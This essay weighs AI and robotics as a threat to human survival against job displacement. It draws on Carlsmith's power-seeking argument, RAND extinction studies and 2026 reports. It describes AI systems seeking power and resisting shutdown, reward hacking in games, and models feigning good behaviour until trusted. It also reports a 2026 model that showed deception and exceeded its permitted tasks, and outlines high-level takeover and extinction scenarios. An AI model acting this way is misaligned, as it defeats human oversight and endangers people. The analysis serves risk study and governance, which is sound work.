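# Could AI and robotics together threaten human survival, and how does that concern compare with job loss?

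## What separates a threat to survival from a threat to jobs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which usually take human intelligence, such as writing a report, planning a delivery route or recognising a face. A robot is a machine that acts in the physical world. Companies are now combining the two, which worries people in two different ways. Some economists, trade unionists and politicians fear that machines will take over paid work faster than people can find new work. Some AI researchers and philosophers fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Many people hold both fears, but evidence for one can be very weak evidence for the other. For example, a warehouse replacing its packers with robots provides almost no evidence about whether AI could end the human race.

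### Four grades of outcome

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. An existential catastrophe of the second kind could leave billions of people alive. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes before examining a two-premise argument that AI threatens humanity.

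1. Extinction. No humans remain. A disease that AI helped to design, and that reached every last refuge, would have this result.
2. Near-extinction. The population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years. A few hundred thousand survivors might live on land for which the machines have no use.
3. Loss of autonomy. People live on, but AI systems dominate so thoroughly that nobody can make meaningful choices or direct their own life. Think of humans as well-fed animals in a good zoo.
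4. Loss of political control. AI systems govern, while individuals still choose their own work, spouse and religion. An AI administration might set the taxes and write the laws, with no election that could remove it.

Cappelen and colleagues count the first three as existential and leave out the fourth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses permanence as the test instead. Its list of existential endpoints includes "permanent human disempowerment", in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. This counts as existential even if everyone stays healthy and rich. By that test, even a mild AI government is an existential catastrophe if nobody can ever overthrow it, whereas a grim one that people overthrow after thirty years is not. Permanence seems the better test, because it is hard to see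 how a species that could never again have a say over its own laws would still be shaping its future.

*Disempowerment*, a broader term than "permanent disempowerment", means that people remain alive but no longer have effective influence over the economy, the state or their own future. It can happen through an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, suddenly or in stages.

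Writers use "loss of control" in two senses, which causes confusion. Cappelen and colleagues use it to mean that AI holds political power. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An AI that copied itself onto servers around the world and evaded every attempt to delete it would fit the second sense, though it might hold no political power.

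### Agents, robots and lost work

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on websites or hand parts of the job to other agents. *Misaligned AI* pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The term does not imply malice or consciousness. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that location instead of collecting the coin.

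*Embodied AI* senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle, drone or other machine. A classical industrial robot, such as an arm that welds car doors, has a body but little autonomy or capacity to reason. An AI assistant has more of both but no body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe embodied AI as a combination of the two. Recent examples have completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little preparation. A robot can injure a person directly by hitting them, whereas somebody has to follow a chatbot's dangerous advice before it causes an accident.

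*Job displacement* is the loss of paid work because a machine now does the task. It is hard to count because it includes jobs that employers never offer. It is also much narrower than "exposure", a term used in many alarming statistics. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are exposed to AI. This means that AI could technically perform some of the tasks in those jobs or help a person perform them, not that 60% of workers will lose their jobs.

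### A recession and a takeover

In one imaginary case, companies spend three years handing clerical, driving and warehouse work to AI agents and robots. Unemployment doubles, people who lose their jobs spend less, shops lay off staff, and the economy shrinks. In a second imaginary case, misaligned AI systems that run data centres, factories and weapons block every attempt to switch them off and gain decisive power over governments.

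| | Automation recession | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people harmed, and how badly | Millions lose income; nearly all survive | Everyone alive and everyone born later; death or subjection |
| Chance of reversing it | Good, over years or decades | Some at the start, little or none later |
| Cause | Ordinary choices by employers, with AI working as intended | Actions by AI systems against human wishes, possibly after human misuse |
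| Timing | Early signs in some occupations | No case so far; experts dispute whether it can happen |

The cases are extremes, and most of the real argument concerns what lies between them.

Job loss could affect an enormous number of people, so scale alone does not separate it from a threat to survival. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and they put mass unemployment in that class. They also reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that ranks risks by scope, from a single person to almost all future generations, and by severity, from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing". A worldwide automation recession would rank high on scope but would be endurable for most of its victims. It would be crushing for some, who would lose their homes or their health. A takeover that ended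 in extinction would rank highest on both scales, because it would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing.

Reversibility is the most important difference in the table. Grey and Segerie use it to distinguish a catastrophe, from which people can eventually recover, from an existential catastrophe, from which they cannot. The Black Death killed a third of Europe but still counts as recoverable. Some writers blur this distinction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, treats catastrophic and existential risks as a single group whose consequences may be "difficult-to-reverse", which is a much weaker condition than being irreversible.

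The stricter meaning also raises the burden of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to an existential outcome into five steps, all of which must happen: an AI-related hazard causes real-world effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, the damage reaches the scale of civilisation, and every route to survival or recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, and predicting a recession requires only the first few. Human populations are scattered and live in very different conditions, so even a global disaster would not automatically reach them all.

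History is fairly encouraging about whether societies can recover from job loss. Bengio and colleagues note that past waves of automation brought significant hardship for displaced workers, but that many workers saw strong gains in real wages in the longer term. Those gains came in economies where people could still do many things that machines could not. Some economists argue that wages and employment could fall a long way if AI outperforms people at nearly every task. The "good" in the table therefore assumes that AI will not become that capable. It also describes society as a whole, and a lorry driver who loses work at 58 may never get it back, even if the economy recovers completely.

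Grey and Segerie group the causes of AI risk under three headings. *Misuse* covers people who deliberately do harm with AI. *Misalignment* covers AI systems that pursue the wrong goals despite good human intentions. *Systemic* risks arise when many organisations adopt AI at once, with no single culprit. The recession is systemic because the harm comes from firms' combined decisions, even though each firm gets what it paid for. A takeover is the standard example of misalignment, although misuse could also start one, since a person could build or instruct an AI to escape human control.

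But mass unemployment shares its systemic heading with much graver risks, including extreme concentration of power and people becoming so dependent on AI that they can't manage without it. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish *active* loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine their overseers, from *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that their own control weakens. Ordinary market choices could then, at least in principle, lead to a recession or to permanent harm. Researchers call the mechanism behind the permanent harm *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence as they are replaced step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. Of the four comparisons, cause distinguishes the two concerns least.

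Timing separates the two threats better, because researchers can already study job loss in employment records. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. But several other studies found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. There is no comparable record for AI takeovers. Some experts consider extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

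In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a severe loss of control. They added that the length of task an agent could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a judgment like this goes out of date quickly. The debates about survival and jobs also differ in timescale. Job forecasts usually cover ten years or less, while Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive the next few thousand years.

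### How robots entered the argument

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned a wide audience that robots could threaten human survival, in a *Wired* magazine essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying organism or machine can keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it. Joy also thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they would not require huge facilities, and he warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

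Joy placed robots last in his sequence of dangers. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), a reply from a well-known technology optimist, lists engineered diseases from college laboratories first, then runaway nanomachines, and then, for any humans left, robots whose intelligence would match and overtake their own. Once an intelligent robot existed, Joy wrote, "it is only a small step to a robot species". His essay also described an economic threat. It quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing for matter, energy and space until prices rose so high that people could no longer afford to live and died out, without any robot needing to attack them.

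Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up some lines of research altogether. Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected relinquishment because he thought a ban on whole fields would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred narrow prohibitions, for example on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called Joy's essay well worth reading but doubted that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime, if at all.

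Brown and Duguid (2001) gave the most careful reply, in *Don't Count Society Out*. They had "even graver doubts" about Joy's small step than about intelligent robots, and they reported a poll of specialists at a 2000 conference on humanoid robots. Asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, the specialists collectively answered zero. Part of Brown and Duguid's case no longer holds. They thought robots would stay limited because they could not learn in any significant way, but modern AI systems are products of machine learning, and in 2025 the best of them reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Brown and Duguid's other argument, that replication depends on the environment, has held up better. An invasive seaweed can overrun a stretch of sea floor only where the conditions suit it and nothing eats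 it, and a robot species would likewise depend on surroundings that people can change.

Robots returned to the centre of the debate in 2025, mainly as workers. Perlo and colleagues listed both physical harm and the displacement of manual labour as risks, and suggested that robots with human-level AI might automate all physical work. That October the US senator Bernie Sanders (2025), in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, warned that robots would replace people in factories, warehouses and restaurants. A month later, in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders repeated an estimate that AI, automation and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. He also asked whether leaders with robot soldiers would go to war more readily, and whether humans might lose control of the planet. By September 2026 he was proposing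 a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A Senate speech that December again raised both job security and the future of humanity.

The 2025 article treats jobs, war and survival as separate questions and gives no argument that job loss leads to a threat to survival. Moravec had made such an argument in the passage about prices that Joy quoted 25 years earlier.

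## Why might capable AI systems act against human survival?

Cappelen and colleagues state the case that AI threatens human survival in two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, meaning capable enough to threaten survival. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of these premises. A footnote in the preprint leaves open how the destruction would happen, whether through weapons, an engineered virus or a gradual loss of economic power.

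The second premise needs more defence than the first. A large hydroelectric dam is powerful enough to drown a city, but it has no tendency to work against the people downstream. Power alone therefore doesn't explain why an AI system would cause harm. In most versions of the argument, the explanation is that the system has a goal.

### Why many different goals favour seeking power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its goals makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B could suffer badly, but the flaw does not threaten humanity, because engineers can notice it and switch the system off. The system would be much more dangerous if it also broke into other computers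 to improve its storm calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it.

The system would have a reason to do both. Extra computing power would help it supply town A, and it can't supply the town once someone has switched it off. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to win at chess, raise a company's sales or prove theorems. Systems with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Carlsmith's list of these intermediate goals, taken from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, consists of staying in operation, preventing changes to one's goals, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

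OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, produced a small example of AI agents learning to control objects without being rewarded for it. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it inside the room. This is modest evidence because the game was simple, it is unclear how much the agents planned, and the researchers were not trying to discourage hoarding, as the developer of a commercial product presumably would.

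Whether an agent seeks power depends on the effort required and the chance of failure, as well as on how useful power would be. Carlsmith uses this to explain why many intelligent people show little interest in power. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous for what they can expect to gain, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This narrows the argument that capable AI systems would seek power, but it also makes it more worrying, because a weak system that people could easily catch and switch off has little to gain from trying. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a much stronger system would behave.

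The argument that AI systems may seek power depends on power being useful, so it would apply even to a planner that had not evolved. This answers critics who attribute human ambition to evolution, which AI systems have not gone through. A stronger objection is that developers can train against power-seeking, which evolution never did. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise stress that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. Carlsmith agrees that this is possible and would be great news. It would require a system that recognises that extra resources would serve its goal, yet reliably leaves them out of its plans. Most people similarly hardly ever consider murder, but the comparison is limited because murder would rarely get them what they want.

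In Carlsmith's account, power-seeking also distinguishes AI from other dangerous technologies. A power-seeking AI system could adapt to human efforts to stop it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't adapt to the clean-up.

### How training can produce the wrong goals

This matters mainly because developers using modern methods can't choose a system's goals exactly. They run the system many times, score what it does and adjust it towards whatever scores well, rather than writing the goals in by hand. This process can go wrong in two ways.

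The score may not measure what the developers want. Carlsmith describes a system that earned points in a simulated boat race by hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Human judges scored another system on picking up objects, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp them. Faults like these are easy to fix in weak systems but harder to fix as systems improve, because a major reason for building a capable AI is that it finds solutions its developers would not have thought of.

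An AI system can earn a perfect score and still learn the wrong goal, as happened with the coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe. The computer scientists Ackley and Littman ran a simulated evolution in which creatures could hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attracted to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave them. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

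A sufficiently intelligent system will probably understand what its developers meant, but it may not share their goal. Similarly, tax evaders usually understand the tax code very well but choose not to follow it.

Such a system might also have a reason to behave well until its developers trust it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a precondition for power-seeking that would make this easier, which is that some systems know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. According to Carlsmith, this kind of deception would succeed only if the system cared about what happens after its release and gained enough from being in use to make the pretence worthwhile, and if the developers, who will be looking for such deception, missed it.

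### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument into six narrower premises about the years up to 2070, because people can reject the same broad premise for different reasons. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems can also make and carry out plans, and predict what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

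| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
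| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Both numbers are very rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

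Carlsmith gave premises 3 and 5 the lowest probabilities. On premise 3, he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but perhaps much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and developers can penalise any power-seeking they see. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. People would respond to a disaster of that size with recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, and disempowering everyone would be a far bigger step than causing such a disaster.

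Physical power, and with it robotics, becomes relevant at premise 5. None of the abilities in premise 1 requires a body, and an AI system could conceivably do a trillion dollars of damage through theft and sabotage over the internet. But it would need physical power to keep control, because the people who have lost power will try to take it back, and they can cut cables and storm buildings. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could take over automated factories, laboratories, drones, weapons and power grids more easily than ones that need human workers. He considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing especially important because a system that controlled them could build many other things.

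He does not treat robots as strictly necessary. A system without them might pay, deceive or threaten people into doing its physical work. But workers can refuse, talk to the police or go on strike, and robots would reduce the need for them. Whether AI could eventually do without humans altogether, and so become *self-sufficient AI*, is a further question. Better robots therefore make premise 5 more likely, because they add to what a misaligned system might one day have at its disposal, but they have almost no bearing on premise 3, that someone will build such a system.

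### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity could survive. They identify four main "survival stories", two in which AI never becomes extremely powerful and two in which it does but humanity survives.

In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten human survival. But a plateau at about the human level might not be low enough. Millions of AI systems, each only as clever as a person, could pose an existential threat if they ran much of the economy and controlled the weapons.

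The second story is a ban on research that makes AI more capable, which Cappelen and colleagues call a *cultural plateau*. There is some precedent, since the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and nuclear accidents made it much harder to build reactors. But air pollution kills around 7 million people a year and has not led to a general ban on the machines that cause it. Countries and companies are also racing one another, so each has a reason to carry on even if all of them would prefer to stop.

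Safety work could make a ban less likely by preventing the accidents that would prompt one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans anything, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They think campaigners for a ban should be ready to make use of accidents and near-accidents when they happen, though they don't conclude that people should let cities be destroyed.

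In the *alignment* story, powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. These goals need not be benevolent. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics might qualify, provided it did not want the world's electricity for its calculations. But an indifferent AI is not worth much to the company that builds it. If a system left for space without harming anyone, its developers would go back to work on one that stayed and made money. Companies want AI workers that pursue the company's interests over long periods, often at a competitor's expense.

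In the last story, *oversight*, some powerful systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues think this would require almost perfect safety, because small risks add up over time. If the risk of destruction were one in a thousand each year, it would come to about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand. They consider survival over a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. The calculation also assumes that the annual risk never falls. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it would stay low, because new abilities will sometimes arrive before the safety methods that can handle them. That seems right while AI keeps improving, but much less obvious for the thousands of years after it stops.

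### From four stories to a probability

Humanity needs only one of the four to work. To find the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have already failed. If each has a 50% chance of saving humanity at the point where it is needed, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

Disagreements about each story become much larger in the total risk. Giving each story a 90% chance puts the risk at 0.01%, while giving each a 10% chance puts it at about 66%, more than six thousand times as high.

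The condition "given that the earlier ones have already failed" makes a great difference to the risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to manage, and that each of the four stories has a 90% chance of working if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. The chance that all four fail is 0.01% in the easy case and 65.61% in the hard case, which averages to about 33%. Multiplying four separate 50% chances of failure would give only 6.25%, because that calculation leaves out the fact that each failure is a sign that AI is hard to manage. After the first failure, the second story's chance of working drops from 50% to 18%. If the earlier stories have all failed, the third has an 11% chance and the fourth 10%.

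Failures could easily be connected in this way. A race between companies makes it harder to agree on a ban and leaves less time for alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI system in conflict with humans would be harder to align and oversee. The connection might sometimes lower the risk below 6.25%, for example if an alignment failure caused a bad but survivable accident that led to a ban.

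They conclude that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. If there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist, alignment and oversight together need more than a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the estimates used. Someone who thinks power-seeking is unlikely will find a 75% or even 99% chance of success reasonable.

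### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Both calculations multiply several uncertain probabilities, and critics have objected to this for opposite reasons. One objection is that it makes the risk look too small. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so each extra premise lowers the result. Six premises at 80% each give only 26%. When judging the later premises, people also struggle to imagine the rather alarming world in which the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For instance, a company might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives to do so.

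*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's breakdown treats safety as the absence of a particular disaster, when humanity may need to reach a state in which disaster is extremely unlikely. If so, the burden of proof shifts, because several things have to go right. The AI researcher Nate Soares similarly objected that there may be many separate routes to catastrophe. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post of Carlsmith's report, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very high to the commenter.

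Chains of premises can also make the risk look too large. Carlsmith worried that his argument was "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this type usually turn out wrong. He also noted that he and his friends and colleagues were already worried about AI. Details can make a story feel more believable, even though each one makes it less probable. Writers on AI risk sometimes move from a video game glitch to human extinction within a couple of pages.

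The best reply to all these critics is that some events require many conditions to be met, and shortening the argument only hides them. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this proved little, since he was by then used to thinking about the original six. The premises seem useful for finding out where two people disagree, but poor for estimating the probability.

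### Will AI stop improving before it becomes dangerous?

If AI progress levels off soon enough, the rest of the argument does not matter. Some researchers think that language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never plan well without a fundamentally new design, however large they get. Others have argued that developers will run out of human writing to train them on.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing computing power more than tenfold a year. Anthropic has informally estimated another threefold gain each year from improvements made after the main training, which brings the total above thirtyfold.

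These figures measure what goes into AI, and progress may not keep pace with them. The growth also cannot continue indefinitely, because larger training runs require more spending on chips and electricity. At 4.5 times a year, a training run would be more than 1,800 times larger after five years. According to the same paper, AI will probably speed up research less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI systems that try to improve themselves, which may need scarce chips and real-world feedback.

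AI progress will surely level off at some point, but this argument depends on whether that happens before or after AI can outperform people at the tasks that bring power. The length of task that AI agents can handle is growing rapidly, which does not suggest that the limit is close. Relying on a plateau for safety is a gamble, since none has begun yet.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more thorough objection, which doesn't require AI to stop improving. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades and under human control. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to change how they work before they get much out of it. Factories needed about forty years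 to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

They also deny that intelligence alone gives an AI system power. A system also needs access to money, machines and permissions, and people decide how much of each it gets. A business won't let a system make important decisions until it has done well on less important ones. On this view, an AI that took its instructions to absurd and destructive lengths would fail at minor office tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

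This argument is strong for incompetent AI, but weaker for a system that behaves well because it is being tested and would behave differently with more freedom. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories also does little to slow down AI companies, which can use their own systems as soon as they build them. And *gradual disempowerment* would happen through slow, voluntary adoption, so AI could be a normal technology without being safe in every respect.

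Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that deception is an engineering problem researchers can study, and that defenders will have AI too. They favour resilience, meaning many overlapping safeguards, over any plan that depends on perfecting one system's goals. They give good reasons to assign lower probabilities to Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5. Their comparison of AI with earlier technologies such as electric motors is less useful against premise 3, because motors have no goals that their makers could get wrong.

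### What happened in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote his report, almost all the evidence on premise 3 came from games and simulations. Some now comes from the leading companies' own models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had expected to launch it in October. The model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

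This fits premise 3 fairly well. A well-funded company with every reason to succeed had built a more capable model and could not get it to meet the company's standards in time. But premise 3 also requires that such a model look attractive to use, and here the company found the problem in testing and held the model back, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month. Deceiving a tester or exceeding instructions is also not the same as trying to gain power over humanity. Such behaviour is evidence that training can leave a model with unwanted behaviour, which is only one of the many steps in the argument.

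OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. The twelve-day pause was short, but it shows that a company can stop when it is worried, which people had often doubted. The incident also shows that a model can cause trouble before anybody decides to release it.

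Some AI company employees are more worried about these models than their employers' public statements suggest. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Their fears are weaker evidence than test results, and people who join AI companies may be unusually inclined to believe in powerful AI. But these employees know things about unreleased models that outside critics don't.

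Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that this would not make a model safe. A company might well use such a model to write its code and design its successor, which would give the model considerable influence even without a public release. Premise 4 would then have to cover systems used inside the companies that built them, where outsiders are much less likely to notice if something goes wrong.

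## Could AI cause human extinction without robots?

An AI system with a reason to get rid of people would still need a way to do it. Most AI runs in data centres, where it can write messages and operate software but can't do physical work. In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how AI might kill everyone.

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptics. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They asked only whether an AI system could kill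 everyone if it tried, and left aside whether it would ever try, which takes up much of Carlsmith's argument.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating

The world's nine nuclear powers together have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if AI launched every one, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, and could start again. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

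The team could not determine whether AI could cause extinction through a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. Some communities would also isolate themselves as soon as they heard the news, so an AI system would have to find them and kill them by other means. The team thought this extremely difficult but would not rule it out.

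The report's most worrying finding concerned climate change. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but deliberate heating with much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it describes AI's potential contribution as uncertain.

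This result is awkward for a study that people often cite as reassuring. One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no extinction scenario exists, whereas three failed scenarios would not prove it. The team also looked at each threat mainly on its own, though the report acknowledges that an attacker could combine several and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, including a natural one. Vermeer's summary is that extinction is not completely out of the question but would be very hard for AI to bring about, and the numbers support the second part well.

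### The four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction and would fail if it lacked any of them. Robots would supply part of the second capability and most of the fourth.

| Capability | Could AI have it without robots? | What robots would add |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Yes | Nothing |
| Control of the key physical systems | Partly, where computers already run the equipment | The ability to do work that now needs human hands |
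| The ability to persuade people and conceal its actions | Yes | Little, except that AI would need fewer human helpers |
| The ability to carry on without human support | Almost certainly not | Repairs, fuel deliveries, construction |

Computers already control a lot of machinery other than robots. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a "robot insurgency" in which rogue AI agents controlled water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. Participants played senior American security officials facing a huge cyberattack, and learned a week later in the scenario that AI agents had caused it. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

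The exercise is poor evidence of what AI can do, because its designers decided in advance what the agents had achieved. It is more informative about how officials might respond. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. An AI system might therefore gain time because governments suspected one another.

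The lack of a body matters most for the fourth capability. According to The Sociable, the RAND report says that physical action in a pandemic scenario would require either human help or generally capable robots. Human help might be enough at first, but a plan to kill everyone would also kill the helpers and the people who keep power stations and data centres running. The AI would then probably stop working while some humans were still alive. A sceptic in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, makes the same point about current and near-future systems, arguing that some humans would survive a collapse of civilisation but the AI would not.

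To avoid this, it would have to be self-sufficient AI.

The deliberate heating scenario may be an exception. The Sociable lists three minimum requirements for it, and the AI's ability to survive without people is not among them. This makes sense because gases that last for centuries would keep warming the planet even if the AI stopped running. In principle, then, an AI system could cause extinction without robots if people unknowingly did the physical work and nobody noticed in time. But the plan would also destroy the AI's own power supply, so it would be little use to a system that wanted people gone in order to pursue another goal. It would suit only a system that valued extinction for its own sake or followed the instructions of a person who did.

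Four months after the extinction study, RAND published *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), on what robots would add to the risk. It compares robots to the "arms and legs" of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. Its main concern is general-purpose robots, which can move around, handle objects skilfully and run advanced AI on board. A hacked humanoid could do much of what a person can, far more than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner. An attacker might be able to take control of millions of such machines with a single software update.

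Even so, their most detailed example falls far short of extinction. They imagine a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach that would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. They add that if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people left to restore services. This is one fairly direct way job displacement could make a robot disaster worse.

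### Could AIs without bodies defeat everyone?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives AI without bodies much better odds in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities in research and planning are, for whatever reason, cooperating to overthrow humanity, and that they can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He argues that they could win through numbers, even if they were no cleverer than people.

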